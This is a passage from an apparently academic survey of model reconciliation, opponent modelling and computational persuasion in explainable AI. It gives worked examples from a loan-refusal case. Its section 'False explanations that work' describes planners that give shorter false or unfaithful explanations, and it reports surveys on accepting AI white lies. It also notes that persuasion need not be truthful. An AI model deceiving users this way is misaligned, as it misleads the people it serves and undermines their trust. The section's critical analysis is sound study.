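The shortest explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If she later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think that Fetch needs a separate crouching step, and its plan will puzzle her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which still works after any later correction. For Fetch, it consists of the second and third facts in the list and omits the one fact in the shorter explanation.

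They tested the method on standard planning problems, creating each user's version by deleting random parts of the robot's description. In two of the three types of problem, the versions differed by ten facts and the shortest explanation needed only one to three of them. In the third type, it needed four or five facts out of five, so it was little or no shorter than a full list of the differences. The search also slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. One problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

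Those tests involved no people, but later ones did. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that participants who saw planning problems on maps understood such explanations and thought them necessary. But there can be several shortest explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Counting the facts in each explanation is therefore not enough to decide which one to give.

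### Two knowledge bases

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) extends the idea from plans to any conclusion that follows from a knowledge base. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation for cases where the explainer's knowledge base entails a conclusion and the user's does not. The explanation consists of a set of statements from the explainer's knowledge base to add to the user's, and a set of statements to remove from the user's. After these changes, the user's knowledge base must entail the conclusion.

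Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues give an example with two small knowledge bases, using bare letters. The table gives these letters meanings from the loan case, where c stands for "the refusal is right".

| Statement | Meaning | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Her income is below the limit. | Bank |
| b | The limit applies to this type of loan. | Bank |
| a ∧ b → c | If a and b are true, the refusal is right. | Bank |
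| d | Her guarantor has withdrawn. | Bank |
| d → ¬e | If he has withdrawn, she has no guarantor. | Bank |
| f | He sent the bank a letter of withdrawal. | Bank |
| f → d | If he sent the letter, he has withdrawn. | Bank |
| e | She has a guarantor. | Applicant |
| e → ¬c | If she has a guarantor, the refusal is wrong. | Applicant |
| g | He promised to back her if her income was low. | Applicant |
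| g ∧ a → ¬f | If he promised that and her income is below the limit, he did not send the letter. | Applicant |

The bank derives c from its first three statements. The applicant derives the opposite from e and e → ¬c. The single-shot explanation adds {a, b, a ∧ b → c} to her knowledge base and removes {e}, which leaves

{a, b, a ∧ b → c, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}.

Now c follows. No smaller change would work. Only one of the bank's statements leads to c, and it needs both a and b. If the applicant kept all her own beliefs as well, she could derive both c and its opposite.

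Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues find the reasons for a conclusion c by assuming ¬c and looking for contradictions. For example, a, b, a ∧ b → c and ¬c cannot all be true, although any three of them can. Removing ¬c leaves exactly the statements needed to derive c.

Before the explanation, the applicant had no view about the letter. Now that she knows her income is below the limit, she can combine a with g and g ∧ a → ¬f to conclude that her guarantor never sent one. The bank believes that he did, so its explanation has settled the disagreement about the refusal but created another about the letter. The explanation also requires her to stop believing that she has a guarantor, but it leaves out the reason because she does not need it to derive c.

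### When the assumption is wrong

So far the bank has known exactly what the applicant believes. Suppose it wrongly assumes that she already knows b, that the limit applies to this type of loan. Its user model is then {b, e, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}, and the shortest explanation adds only {a, a ∧ b → c} and removes {e}. In the user model, c follows. The real applicant ends up with

{a, a ∧ b → c, e → ¬c, g, g ∧ a → ¬f}.

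c does not follow from these statements, because all five hold in the possible world where a and g are true and b, c, e and f are false. The applicant can no longer derive ¬c either, since she has given up e. She has lost her own reason for thinking the refusal wrong and received only part of the bank's reason for thinking it right. The bank checks the explanation against its user model and counts the explanation as a success.

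The opposite mistake can be harmless. If the applicant knows b and the bank thinks she doesn't, the bank tells her one thing she already knew. The mistake does more damage when the belief missing from the user model is an objection. If the bank doesn't know she believes e, it will add its three statements and remove nothing. She is then left with a contradiction, or more likely rejects the explanation. An explainer that is unsure should therefore assume the user lacks the beliefs that help its case and holds the ones that count against it.

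### Where assumed models come from

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues list three usual assumptions of model reconciliation: the explainer's knowledge is correct, the explainer has an approximation of the user's knowledge, and neither involves probabilities. They suggest building the approximation from past interactions, and note that in the worst case it may be empty. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues avoided the problem of obtaining this approximation by assuming that the robot receives the user's knowledge in the same format as its own.

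Sometimes a system can infer from the task what a person knows. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot searching a damaged building while a commander directs it from outside. She has a map from before the disaster, so the robot can expect her to know the old layout but not which paths rubble has since blocked.

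A designer can also sort users into types, or stereotypes, which Elaine Rich introduced to user modelling in 1979. Once a system has used a few clues to assign someone a stereotype, it can assume many other things about them. At the bank, an applicant who mentions her accountant might be classed as financially experienced, and the system would then leave out the rule about income limits. If she hired the accountant because she finds such rules baffling, the system has made the same mistake about b as in the previous example.

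Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, treat expertise more systematically. They assume that a less expert user has a coarser version of the robot's description. Leaving out different facts produces a range of versions, from the expert's to the novice's. In their example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, and an operator asks why it does not go straight to the rock. The operator's version might lack any of four facts, three about battery levels and one about storage.

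The direct route must work in her version for her to suggest it, which leaves six possible versions. An explanation that rules out the direct route in the two coarsest of these also rules it out in the other four, so the rover does not have to find out which one is hers. It only needs to tell her that sampling requires a battery level above 75%. The method assumes that her version is incomplete but otherwise correct, so none of the versions fits an operator who believes that the rover recharges as it drives.

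In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a simple labelling model to predict which information would clear up a user's confusion, instead of writing out the user's knowledge. This greatly reduces the designer's guesswork, but a new user gets explanations that suit the people who supplied the labels.

More recent work uses language models to guess what the user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that asking people to describe everything they believe is too cumbersome for a robot that assists them. It instead uses a language model to predict where the user and the robot disagree, based on the user's question and the robot's data. The prediction is still an assumption about the user, and a designer can no longer check it by reading the user model.

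*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects modelling the recipient when one party hands a task over to another. It argues that such a model would be an estimate nobody could verify, and that judging its outputs would require further assumptions. The system it describes instead reconciles the available reports about the task. It does not tailor its output to the recipient, but claims about the task are easier to check than claims about what someone believes.

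### Explaining to several possible listeners

An explainer that cannot settle on one user model can look for an explanation that works for every model in a set. If the bank is unsure whether the applicant knows b, it has two candidate models of her. Adding {a, b, a ∧ b → c} and removing {e} works for both, though stating b is unnecessary if she already knew it.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a conformant explanation. Their rescue robot is unsure about four yes-or-no points, including whether the commander thinks a certain path is open, so there are 16 possible user models. The explanation that covers all 16 has three statements. The commander already knew one of them, that clearing a passage takes a working hand. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundant statements can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

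The number of user models doubles with every uncertain point, but the robot only has to check two extreme cases. In the most favourable case, every helpful effect in doubt occurs and no requirement in doubt applies. In the least favourable case, none of those effects occurs and all of those requirements apply. A plan that works in the least favourable case works in all of them, and if the most favourable case allows no better plan, no other case does. A plan that passes both checks is therefore optimal for every user model in the set.

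The method also works for a group of people who each know different things, since their user models form a set too. To shorten the explanation, the robot can first ask questions and leave out what the answers show to be unnecessary, though answering takes the person some time and effort. The guarantee holds only if the person's actual beliefs match one of the models in the set.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues instead use probabilities, attaching a weight to each belief in the user model. The probability of a possible world is proportional to exp(w), where w is the total weight of the beliefs that are true in that world. Their worked example again uses letters, but it also fits the loan case. The bank knows that the guarantor is the applicant's brother, that he has withdrawn, and that the refusal is right if he has withdrawn. The applicant believes that the guarantor is her brother and that,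 if he is, he has not withdrawn. Each of her two beliefs has weight 2.

At first she gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 of being right. Hearing the bank's rule about withdrawal raises this only to 0.55. Hearing both the rule and the news that her brother has withdrawn would raise it to 1, if she believed them. But she currently gives those two statements together a probability of just under 0.1, so she probably won't believe them. The bank has to challenge her belief that her brother would not withdraw. If she takes that belief to be false, the probability she gives the bank's two statements rises to 0.5.

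A system without probabilities would have missed this resistance. But the probabilistic framework needs the right weights, and it assumes that the explainer has them before giving any explanation.

### A robot that does not know the human's model

*On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) starts without a user model. (This is Ho Tuan Dung, not the Dung of argumentation frameworks.) The robot proposes a plan and an explanation, and the human's reply shows where her beliefs differ from the robot's. She can accept, say that she already knew part of the explanation, explain why the plan would not work, or suggest a shorter one.

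In their example, block *a* sits on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The robot plans to take *a* off *b*, put *a* down, pick up *b* and stack *b* on *a*. The human replies that stacking *b* on *a* is enough. The robot infers from this what she is missing, and tells her that it can only stack a block it is holding. She then suggests picking up *b* first. The robot answers that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top, and she agrees to its plan.

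A third difference remains, because the human still does not know that a block must be on another before it can be lifted off it. Her mistake did not affect this problem, so the conversation did not reveal it. Another problem, with three blocks, would reveal it, because there it leads her to suggest a plan that cannot work. Agreement on one decision is therefore weak evidence that the user will understand the next.

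The tests used a program in place of the human. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds, and longer explanations did not consistently take more rounds. Dung and Son's system was generally slower than systems that started with the human's model. It took 4,124 seconds on one blocks problem, compared with 23 and 310 for two earlier systems. Planning took up most of that time because both sides had to replan during the dialogue.

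The simulated human gave unusually helpful feedback: when she judged that a plan failed, she named the exact step and the condition that was not met. A loan applicant who says "that can't be right" gives the bank much less information. Dung and Son also assume that both sides tell the truth, communicate perfectly and use the same vocabulary.

### False explanations that work

In model reconciliation, an explanation passes if the decision follows from the corrected user model. The corrections do not have to be true, so a false explanation can pass, and it may be shorter than a true one.

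Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give an example from a search for survivors after an earthquake. A rescuer takes a long route because rubble blocks several places. Her teammate, whose map shows a direct route through a door on the left, asks why. Mentioning one pile of rubble would not explain her route, so an honest answer has to list every pile. She could satisfy him in one sentence by saying that the door is blocked, but that would be untrue.

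The founding paper of 2017 had anticipated the problem. Its rule that every edit must agree with the robot's own description excludes the lie about the door. Chakraborti and colleagues noted that without this rule a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own knowledge. The danger comes from the user model itself, since a system that can calculate what would correct a person's beliefs can also calculate what would mislead them. (Agreeing with whatever the user already thinks, which in language models is called sycophancy, is a different failing.)

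Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people what they thought of such lies. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), reports 147 participants. They were online workers paid $1 each. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, a second judged a robot that lied to a human, and a third imagined lying to a robot. All participants rated their agreement with each lie on a five-point scale.

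Participants leaned towards accepting the white lie about the door. Support was strongest when the listener was a robot, at about 60%. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, only the group with a robot teammate remained positive. Participants were more divided over falsely reporting an area as searched to steer a teammate elsewhere. Across all the scenarios, they tended to be clearly for or against misleading a teammate, with no consensus.

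In *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019), Kambhampati described the work as a study of when people would let AI systems tell *them* white lies. However, none of the participants imagined being the person deceived. They may also have judged a lie more kindly in an imagined emergency with lives at stake than they would at a bank. Support fell when the lie was likely to be discovered, which suggests that many would object to being deceived themselves.

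The 2019 paper also draws on medicine, where doctors were once largely free to hide bad news for the patient's good. It notes that support for this has fallen sharply among doctors and patients. Patients cannot properly consent to treatment without the facts, and placebos stop working once people learn that doctors deceive them. A lie about a door might save time once, but a robot that works with the same team for years would risk its credibility with every lie.

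Requiring every added statement to be true in the explainer's own model is a good rule, but it leaves three gaps. First, the explainer's model can be wrong. If the bank has confused two customers and the letter came from someone else's guarantor, f satisfies the rule even though it is false.

The second gap is in how removals are defined. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues treat removed statements as false from the explainer's point of view, but their definition requires only that these come from the user's knowledge base. In the example with two knowledge bases, instead of removing e, the bank could remove e → ¬c, the rule that a guarantor would make the refusal wrong. The explanation would be just as short, and c would still follow. But the applicant would still believe that she has a guarantor, which the bank thinks false, and she would have given up a rule that the bank has no reason to reject.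 The bank's knowledge entails that she has no guarantor, so in classical logic it also entails any statement of the form "if she has a guarantor, then ...".

The third gap is that a true statement may have played no part in the decision. The rescuer could say that the left and right blocks of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. This explains her route and satisfies the rule about truth, but it would not be faithful, because she did not use it to plan. Participants liked this explanation, and only 15% opposed it when both teammates were human. Support was higher when a robot gave it.

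## Choosing arguments by what the listener believes and cares about

In model reconciliation, the explainer looks for a correction that makes a decision follow from the listener's beliefs. Someone trying to persuade the listener also has to allow for the reply, because an argument that looks strong may invite an objection that defeats it. Researchers who study persuasion dialogues call the two parties the persuader and the persuadee. When both are computer programs, researchers often call the persuadee the opponent and the user model an opponent model.

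### Which arguments the opponent knows

*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) describes three ways to choose an argument when the opponent may not know everything the persuader knows. All three use Dung's argument graphs. The opponent model is recursive, so it can include what the opponent believes about the persuader's knowledge. In the loan case, an applicant who thinks the bank has heard about her tenant's notice may not mention the rent, because she can foresee the bank's reply.

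The first approach uses one such model to find the best move. The second considers several possible models and gives each a probability. Suppose the bank can defend its refusal by citing either the applicant's income or her two missed payments. It estimates a 60% chance that she knows a good reply about her income and a 30% chance that she knows one about the missed payments. Citing the missed payments has a 70% chance of success, compared with 40% for citing her income, so the bank should cite the missed payments.

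The third approach adds "virtual arguments", which the persuader does not know but presumes to exist. If the bank thinks there is an even chance that the applicant has another answer about the payments, the payments argument's chance of success falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and her income becomes the better choice. Rienstra and colleagues found that adding virtual arguments improved an agent's performance in simulated dialogues. A virtual argument allows for objections that the designer did not list, but because it has no content, the bank can only avoid the topic and cannot prepare a reply.

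### Predicting arguments from past dialogues

Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, estimate such probabilities from earlier conversations with other people. In their example, one agent recommends an Indian restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper. A second agent objects that one chef's opinion is not enough, and the first replies that this chef won a national award. If the second agent later meets someone else who cites the same review, it can expect that person to know about the award too.

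The system records these links in a graph. The weight of the link from argument X to argument Y is

w(X, Y) = (number of opponents who used X and then Y) / (number who used X),

where Y must come after X in the same line of dispute. If 40 loan applicants have said that the bank left out their rent, and 30 of them went on to say that flats in their street find new tenants quickly, the weight is 0.75. The bank can then give a 75% chance that the next applicant who mentions rent also knows the point about new tenants.

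Several known arguments can point to the same new one. With two links, the probability is 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂). In one example from the paper, the opponent has already used arguments B and H. Both point to F, which gets a probability of 0.82, and B also points to D, which gets 0.6. The system then compares the possible additions to its opponent model:

- neither D nor F: 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072
- D alone: 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108
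- F alone: 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.328
- both: 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492

It adds both, although there is a slightly better than even chance that this is wrong.

The paper treats the exact probabilities as too slow to compute when many links lead to one argument, so it estimates them by random sampling. But because it assumes that the links are independent, multiplying as above would give the exact answer quickly. On randomly generated graphs, the average error of the estimates fell below 0.1 after 15 samples. These tests compare the estimates with the graph's own weights, so they do not show whether real people know the arguments that the graph predicts they know.

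They might not, for several reasons. After a single dialogue every link has weight 1, so the system needs many conversations before its weights are informative. The method also counts only what people say, so an applicant who knew that flats rent quickly, but saw no need to mention it, counts as evidence that people like her do not know it. If applicants took several of their arguments from the same advice leaflet, the links are not independent.

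*Building Support-based Opponent Models in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Modgil and Black, 2015) adds further kinds of link between arguments. For example, two arguments that attack the same target may be linked, and the link is stronger if the conclusion of one is a premise of the other. The paper also cites Black and Hunter's finding that some ways of updating an opponent model can leave the persuader worse off.

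### From knowing an argument to believing it

Both designs focus on which arguments the other party knows. In *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hunter (2015) instead models which arguments the user believes. The dialogues are "asymmetric" because only the system presents arguments. In *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, Hunter (2016) points out that a user who cannot reply with her own arguments can resist the system's arguments only by disbelieving them.

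A person's beliefs need not follow Dung's rules, since someone who knows that B attacks A may still believe A and think B is nonsense. Hunter's model allows for this by assigning a probability to each possible world, meaning each set of arguments that the user might believe. With two arguments there are four worlds, and the user's degree of belief in A is the total probability of the worlds that contain A.

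The simplest update assumes that the user believes whatever the system tells her. When the system asserts A, each world without A passes its probability to the world that is the same except that it contains A. In symbols, for every world X that contains A,

P′(X) = P(X) + P(X without A),

and every other world gets 0.

Suppose the bank argues that the applicant's income is too low (A), and she objects that the figure leaves out her rent (B). Later systems let users pick counterarguments from a menu, and the same kind of update can handle her choice of B. The update moves all the probability to worlds that contain B but not A, since B attacks A.

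| What she believes | At first | After the bank asserts A | After she replies with B | After A, softer rule | After B, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.180 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.027 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.695 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.098 |

After one sentence from the bank, the model assigns probability 1 to her believing A. A system that relied on this model would have no reason to defend A further. After her reply, the model assigns probability 1 to her rejecting A. Any other starting probabilities would have led to the same final column of zeros and a single 1, so after two moves the model retains none of what the bank knew about her at the start.

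Other update rules can fail at this point. The usual rule deletes the worlds that conflict with the new information and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the bank had used this rule after asserting A, "B only" would have had probability 0. Her reply leaves that world as the only candidate, and scaling cannot raise a probability from 0. Hunter's rule avoids this problem because it moves probability between worlds instead of deleting them.

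A softer version of the rule moves only a fraction k of the probability. With k = 0.75, as in the last two columns, the bank's assertion raises her belief in A from 0.3 to 0.825, and her reply lowers it to about 0.21. No world's probability reaches 0, so the model can recover from a mistake, and the probabilities still partly reflect her initial beliefs.

*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) softens the update differently. It raises the probability of the worlds that fit an argument by an amount that depends on how probable the argument itself is. Suppose a system multiplies worlds that contain A by 0.8 and the others by 0.2, then rescales. With the starting probabilities in the table, her belief in A rises from 0.3 to only 0.63, because this kind of update gives her earlier doubts more weight. (Tang and colleagues have compared their own system, Persona,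 with Hunter's methods.)

People seem to change their minds by degrees. Hunter describes an experiment by Rahwan and colleagues in which participants rated their confidence in an argument. Their confidence did not necessarily fall to zero when a second argument attacked the first, or recover fully when a third argument defeated the second. But the right amount of softening probably varies between people and arguments, so using a single k for everyone adds another assumption about the listener. Hunter also suggests different updates for credulous, sceptical and rational users, but the system must then know which kind of user it has.

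### Planning several moves ahead

A system that models the user's beliefs can compare whole dialogues instead of single arguments. The strongest argument may need two or three supporting ones, and the user may leave before hearing them. Suppose one argument would convince her with probability 0.6 but takes three rounds, while another would convince her with probability 0.5 in one. If she has a 20% chance of leaving in each round, the longer dialogue succeeds with probability 0.8³ × 0.6 = 0.31 and the shorter one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

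Sometimes a system does best to ask a question before it gives another argument, even though this takes an extra turn. In one of Hunter's examples, a system suggests an exercise class to a user, who finds classes boring. It then suggests indoor climbing, which she says is too expensive. The system asks whether she works instead of arguing about the price. She does not, so it answers her objection by telling her that the local sports centre offers a free climbing course to people registered as unemployed, and she agrees to try it.

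Even a modest set of arguments allows too many dialogues for a system to check them all. Hadoux and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations and spends more time on the moves that have gone well so far. Their system simulates the user's choices, updates her simulated beliefs after each argument, and scores the result by her beliefs and concerns. This is fast enough for the system to plan again after each real reply. A mistake in the user model affects both the replies the system predicts and the score it gives to each outcome.

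### What an argument is about

Two people can believe the same arguments and still respond to different ones. In a paper on dialogue as a game, Hunter considers participants who could both accept the same two arguments, but one would gain more from the first and the other from the second. A persuader who knows which argument benefits the opponent more can choose one the opponent would be glad to accept.

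Concerns are a simpler way to represent such differences. Hadoux and Hunter (2019), in *Comfort or safety?*, label each argument with the concerns it relates to, such as health or time. The label is the same whether the effect is good or bad, so "Cycling will improve your health" and "Cycling will make you breathe in exhaust fumes" are both labelled "Health".

Concerns resemble the values in Bench-Capon's frameworks, where a ranking of values determines which attacks succeed and therefore which arguments an audience can accept. A ranking of concerns instead helps the system choose among the available replies, without changing the graph.

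In one of the paper's examples, a doctor wants a student to exercise, and the student says that sport is boring. The doctor could answer that sport improves health and helps with studying, or that it improves health and helps people make friends. The student cares most about getting a good degree, then about social life, and not at all about health. The system's algorithm compares each concern of one argument with each concern of the other:

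- Studying beats health and also beats social life, which gives the first argument two wins.
- Social life beats health, which gives the second argument one win.
- Health against health is a tie.

The doctor should therefore mention studying.

### Collecting concerns from a crowd

Hadoux and Hunter tested this idea on city cycling. From web pages and forums they collected 51 arguments, including the claim that the system would defend, "You should cycle to work." They chose eight types of concern: time, fitness, health, environment, personal economy, city economy, safety and comfort. Twenty online workers then picked the most appropriate type for each argument. Two failed attention checks, and the other 18 agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

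A second group of 50 people compared the concerns in pairs, and 49 passed the checks. Their answers were not random, but they often did not form a ranking. For example, someone might put safety above time, time above comfort, and comfort above safety. Only 22 of the 49 had a clear top concern or group of concerns. The designers therefore kept the answers as separate pairs instead of forcing them into rankings.

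Asking every new user about every pair would take too long, so Hadoux and Hunter trained decision trees to predict the answers from a person's age, sex, occupation and similar details, and from a ten-item personality test. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a short series of questions. Trained on data from the second group, the trees had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for guessing in proportion to the answers in the data.

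However, the trees hardly distinguished between users. The argument graph required predictions for 22 pairs of concerns, and the system used the same prediction for every user in 17 of them. Most of the user model therefore described the average participant and was fixed before any dialogue began.

### Did it persuade people?

In the final experiment, 99 people in Britain each talked to one of two chatbots about cycling to work. One chatbot chose its replies based on the participant's predicted concerns, and the other chose at random. All participants had jobs with regular hours, and none already walked or cycled to work. They chose their counterarguments from menus and could also say that none was appropriate, which ended the dialogue. Before and after the dialogue, they rated their belief that they should cycle to work from −5 to 5.

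| | Chosen by concerns (50 people) | Chosen at random (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief rose | 26% | 22% |
| Belief fell | 12% | 24% |
| Average change | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Average change among those who changed | 0.88 | −0.14 |
| Moved from negative to positive | 6% | 6% |
| Moved from positive to negative | 0% | 4% |

Most people did not change their belief, and many already agreed with the claim. The average difference between the groups was about 0.4 points on a ten-point range. Most of this difference seems to come from people who believed the claim less after talking to the chatbot that chose arguments at random. Choosing arguments by people's concerns persuaded hardly any more people, and the same share of each group moved from disbelief to belief.

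Hadoux and Hunter report a statistically significant difference (p < 0.035), but their test treats the concern-based chatbot's results as the exact expected rates, so it allows for chance only in the other group. A standard chi-square test on the same counts, which allows for chance in both groups, gives p of about 0.27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would not show that tailoring caused it. Random choice is a weak comparison because it can produce an argument about the city's economy, which was no participant's top concern. A chatbot that gave every user the most popular kind of argument might have done just as well. To test tailoring, researchers would need to compare the system with that chatbot, or with one that gave each participant arguments chosen for somebody else.

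In 2021, Hadoux and colleagues tested a system that combined the planning method described above with crowdsourced data on beliefs and concerns. It persuaded people better than a baseline that used neither kind of data. The two systems also differed in planning, so the result does not show which of the three differences helped. The paper also cites chatbot studies by Chalaguine and Hunter as evidence that addressing a person's concerns can make persuasion more likely to succeed.

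The menus also limit which objections participants can express. The designers used them because software at the time could not interpret free text well enough. A participant who would not cycle because she has to drop a child at nursery might find no option that fits. Her only honest choice would then end the conversation, showing that the list is incomplete but not what is missing. Language models can now interpret a typed objection, but the system still needs an answer to it.

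### From persuading to explaining

Much of this also applies to a system that explains its decisions. The system can use past conversations to guess what someone knows, assign probabilities to different possibilities instead of relying on a single guess, and ask a question when the answer would change what it says next.

Hadoux and Hunter's chatbot succeeded if the participant's belief in the claim went up, but this measure of success does not carry over to explainable AI. Hunter writes that persuasion "is not normative", meaning that no rule stops a persuader from using an untrue or irrational argument if it works, although this may backfire with some audiences and raises moral and regulatory problems. How convincing an argument is does not depend on how correct it is. For example, Hunter notes that some people are persuaded by the claim that homeopathy must have some basis because it has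 lasted so long.

Suppose the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was below its minimum and she had changed jobs twice in a year. The bank's user model predicts that she cares most about financial security. A persuader might tell her that the refusal protects her from debt. Even if that were true, it would not be faithful to the decision, because it was not one of the bank's reasons. An explainer can still use her concerns to decide whether to begin with her income or her job changes.

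The score that guides the planning has to change as well. The bank could test whether the applicant understands the refusal, rather than how far she agrees with it, by asking her what would have led to a different decision. The training data would also need to change, because Hadoux and Hunter asked people which counterarguments they found most persuasive, while an explainer needs data on which reasons people misunderstand.

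## Learning the listener's beliefs during the dialogue

Persona, which Tang and colleagues presented in April 2025, builds its user model from the conversation itself, whereas Hadoux and Hunter's cycling chatbot had most of its model in place before the conversation began. Persona's inputs are a dialogue trace, which records who gave which argument, and a number for the user's confidence in each argument. After every argument, it converts that confidence into a probability and uses it to update its estimate of the user's beliefs. The same three researchers described a simpler version a year earlier in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*.

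### From stated confidence to probability

A person who reports 60% confidence in an argument may not behave like someone who gives it a probability of 0.6. Persona's correction for this comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People tend to give small chances too much weight in their choices, and moderate and large chances too little. A probability weighting function is a curve that describes this distortion. The 2024 version of the system uses a curve that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

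τ = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability of the argument and τ is the trust that the user reports in it. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the curve bends. With γ = 1, trust equals probability. With γ = 0.7, a probability of 0.05 gives a trust of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.9 gives a trust of about 0.78.

The system knows the trust and needs the probability, so it has to run the curve backwards. This formula has no simple inverse, and the researchers solved it numerically. Some of their results show how much depends on γ:

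| Trust the user reports | Probability if γ = 0.5 | Probability if γ = 0.7 | Probability if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.922 |
| 0.7 | 0.959 | 0.826 | 0.724 |
| 0.5 | 0.804 | 0.566 | 0.504 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.178 |

Two users who both report trust of 0.5 could therefore have quite different beliefs, and the system needs a way to find the γ that suits each user.

Persona's curve has two parameters, s and r, which lets it fit more kinds of people. A common two-parameter curve shows what the second parameter can add. It raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to a power, which bends the curve, and multiplies them by a constant, which makes the person more or less confident overall. Inverting the curve means dividing by the constant and then taking the root. In Tang and colleagues' example, a confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.67. The common curve gives the same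 result with a power of 0.8 and a constant of 0.85, because a confidence of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and (1.5/0.85)^(1/0.8) = 2.03, which is a probability of 0.67. Many other pairs of values also turn 0.6 into 0.67, so a single answer cannot determine both parameters.

Tang and colleagues fit s and r to each user by grid search, trying every pair from a grid of candidate values and keeping the pair that fits that user's data best. The 2024 paper also fits γ to each person, using their rankings of several views of the topic after each round of dialogue. Values of γ fitted to two rounds gave better predictions than values fitted to one. The best predictions came from fitting γ to all the rounds, including the ones being predicted, which the researchers call unrealistic. A system that personalises its curve in this way has to ask the user for rankings as well as her confidence, and its predictions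 are weakest early in the conversation, when it has the least data.

It is also unclear whether prospect theory applies here. In a gambling experiment, the researcher knows the true chance of winning and can measure how heavily it counts in a person's choices. Someone may know that a ticket has a 1% chance of winning and still pay too much for it, so the curve describes choices more than beliefs. In a dialogue, nobody knows the "true" probability behind an applicant's confidence in the bank's argument. The curve is better understood as a flexible way to convert ratings into predictions of rankings, and it may do that well without correctly describing how people judge arguments.

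### Updating eight possible worlds

Tang and colleagues' two conflicting arguments use three basic statements, about the refusal, the applicant's income and her guarantor. Each statement can be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds, and Persona initially assigns each world a probability of 1/8.

The bank argues first. Its premises are that her income is below the limit and that, if so, the refusal is right. A world fits an argument if all its premises are true there, and two of the eight worlds fit this one. The applicant's confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability p of 0.67. The new probability of each world is then:

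- P(world) / P(A) × p, if the world fits the argument A
- P(world) / (1 − P(A)) × (1 − p), if it does not

P(A) is the total probability of the worlds that fit, which starts at 0.25. The two fitting worlds then share 0.67 equally, and the other six share 0.33.

The applicant replies that the refusal is wrong because she has a guarantor. Suppose her confidence in this argument converts to 0.8. Two other worlds fit the argument, and the system applies the same formula to the probabilities from the first update.

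| Refusal | Income | Guarantor | At first | After the bank's argument | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | below limit | no | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.075 |
| right | below limit | yes | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.075 |
| right | above limit | no | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| right | above limit | yes | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| wrong | below limit | no | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| wrong | below limit | yes | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.400 |
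| wrong | above limit | no | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| wrong | above limit | yes | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.400 |

The system estimates any belief by adding up the rows. Its estimate of her belief that the refusal is right rises from 0.5 to 0.78, then falls to 0.18. Its estimate of her belief that she has a guarantor stays at 0.5, then rises to 0.89.

The system's estimate of how strongly she believes her income is below the limit makes less sense. It rises from 0.5 to 0.78 after the bank's argument, then falls to 0.56 after her reply, although she said nothing about her income. It falls because the two worlds that fit her reply differ only in her income, and the system had given both the same probability. A real applicant might well accept that her income is too low and think that guarantors are meant for such cases. A bank that relied on the estimate might explain the income figure to her again.

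The rating also doesn't show which part of an argument the user doubts. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a trust rating of 0.2 could mean the user rejects a premise, the step from the premises to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself. For example, an applicant who knows her income is above the limit and one who thinks the limit is unfair could give the bank's argument the same low rating. The formula would update their user models identically, even though they need different explanations.

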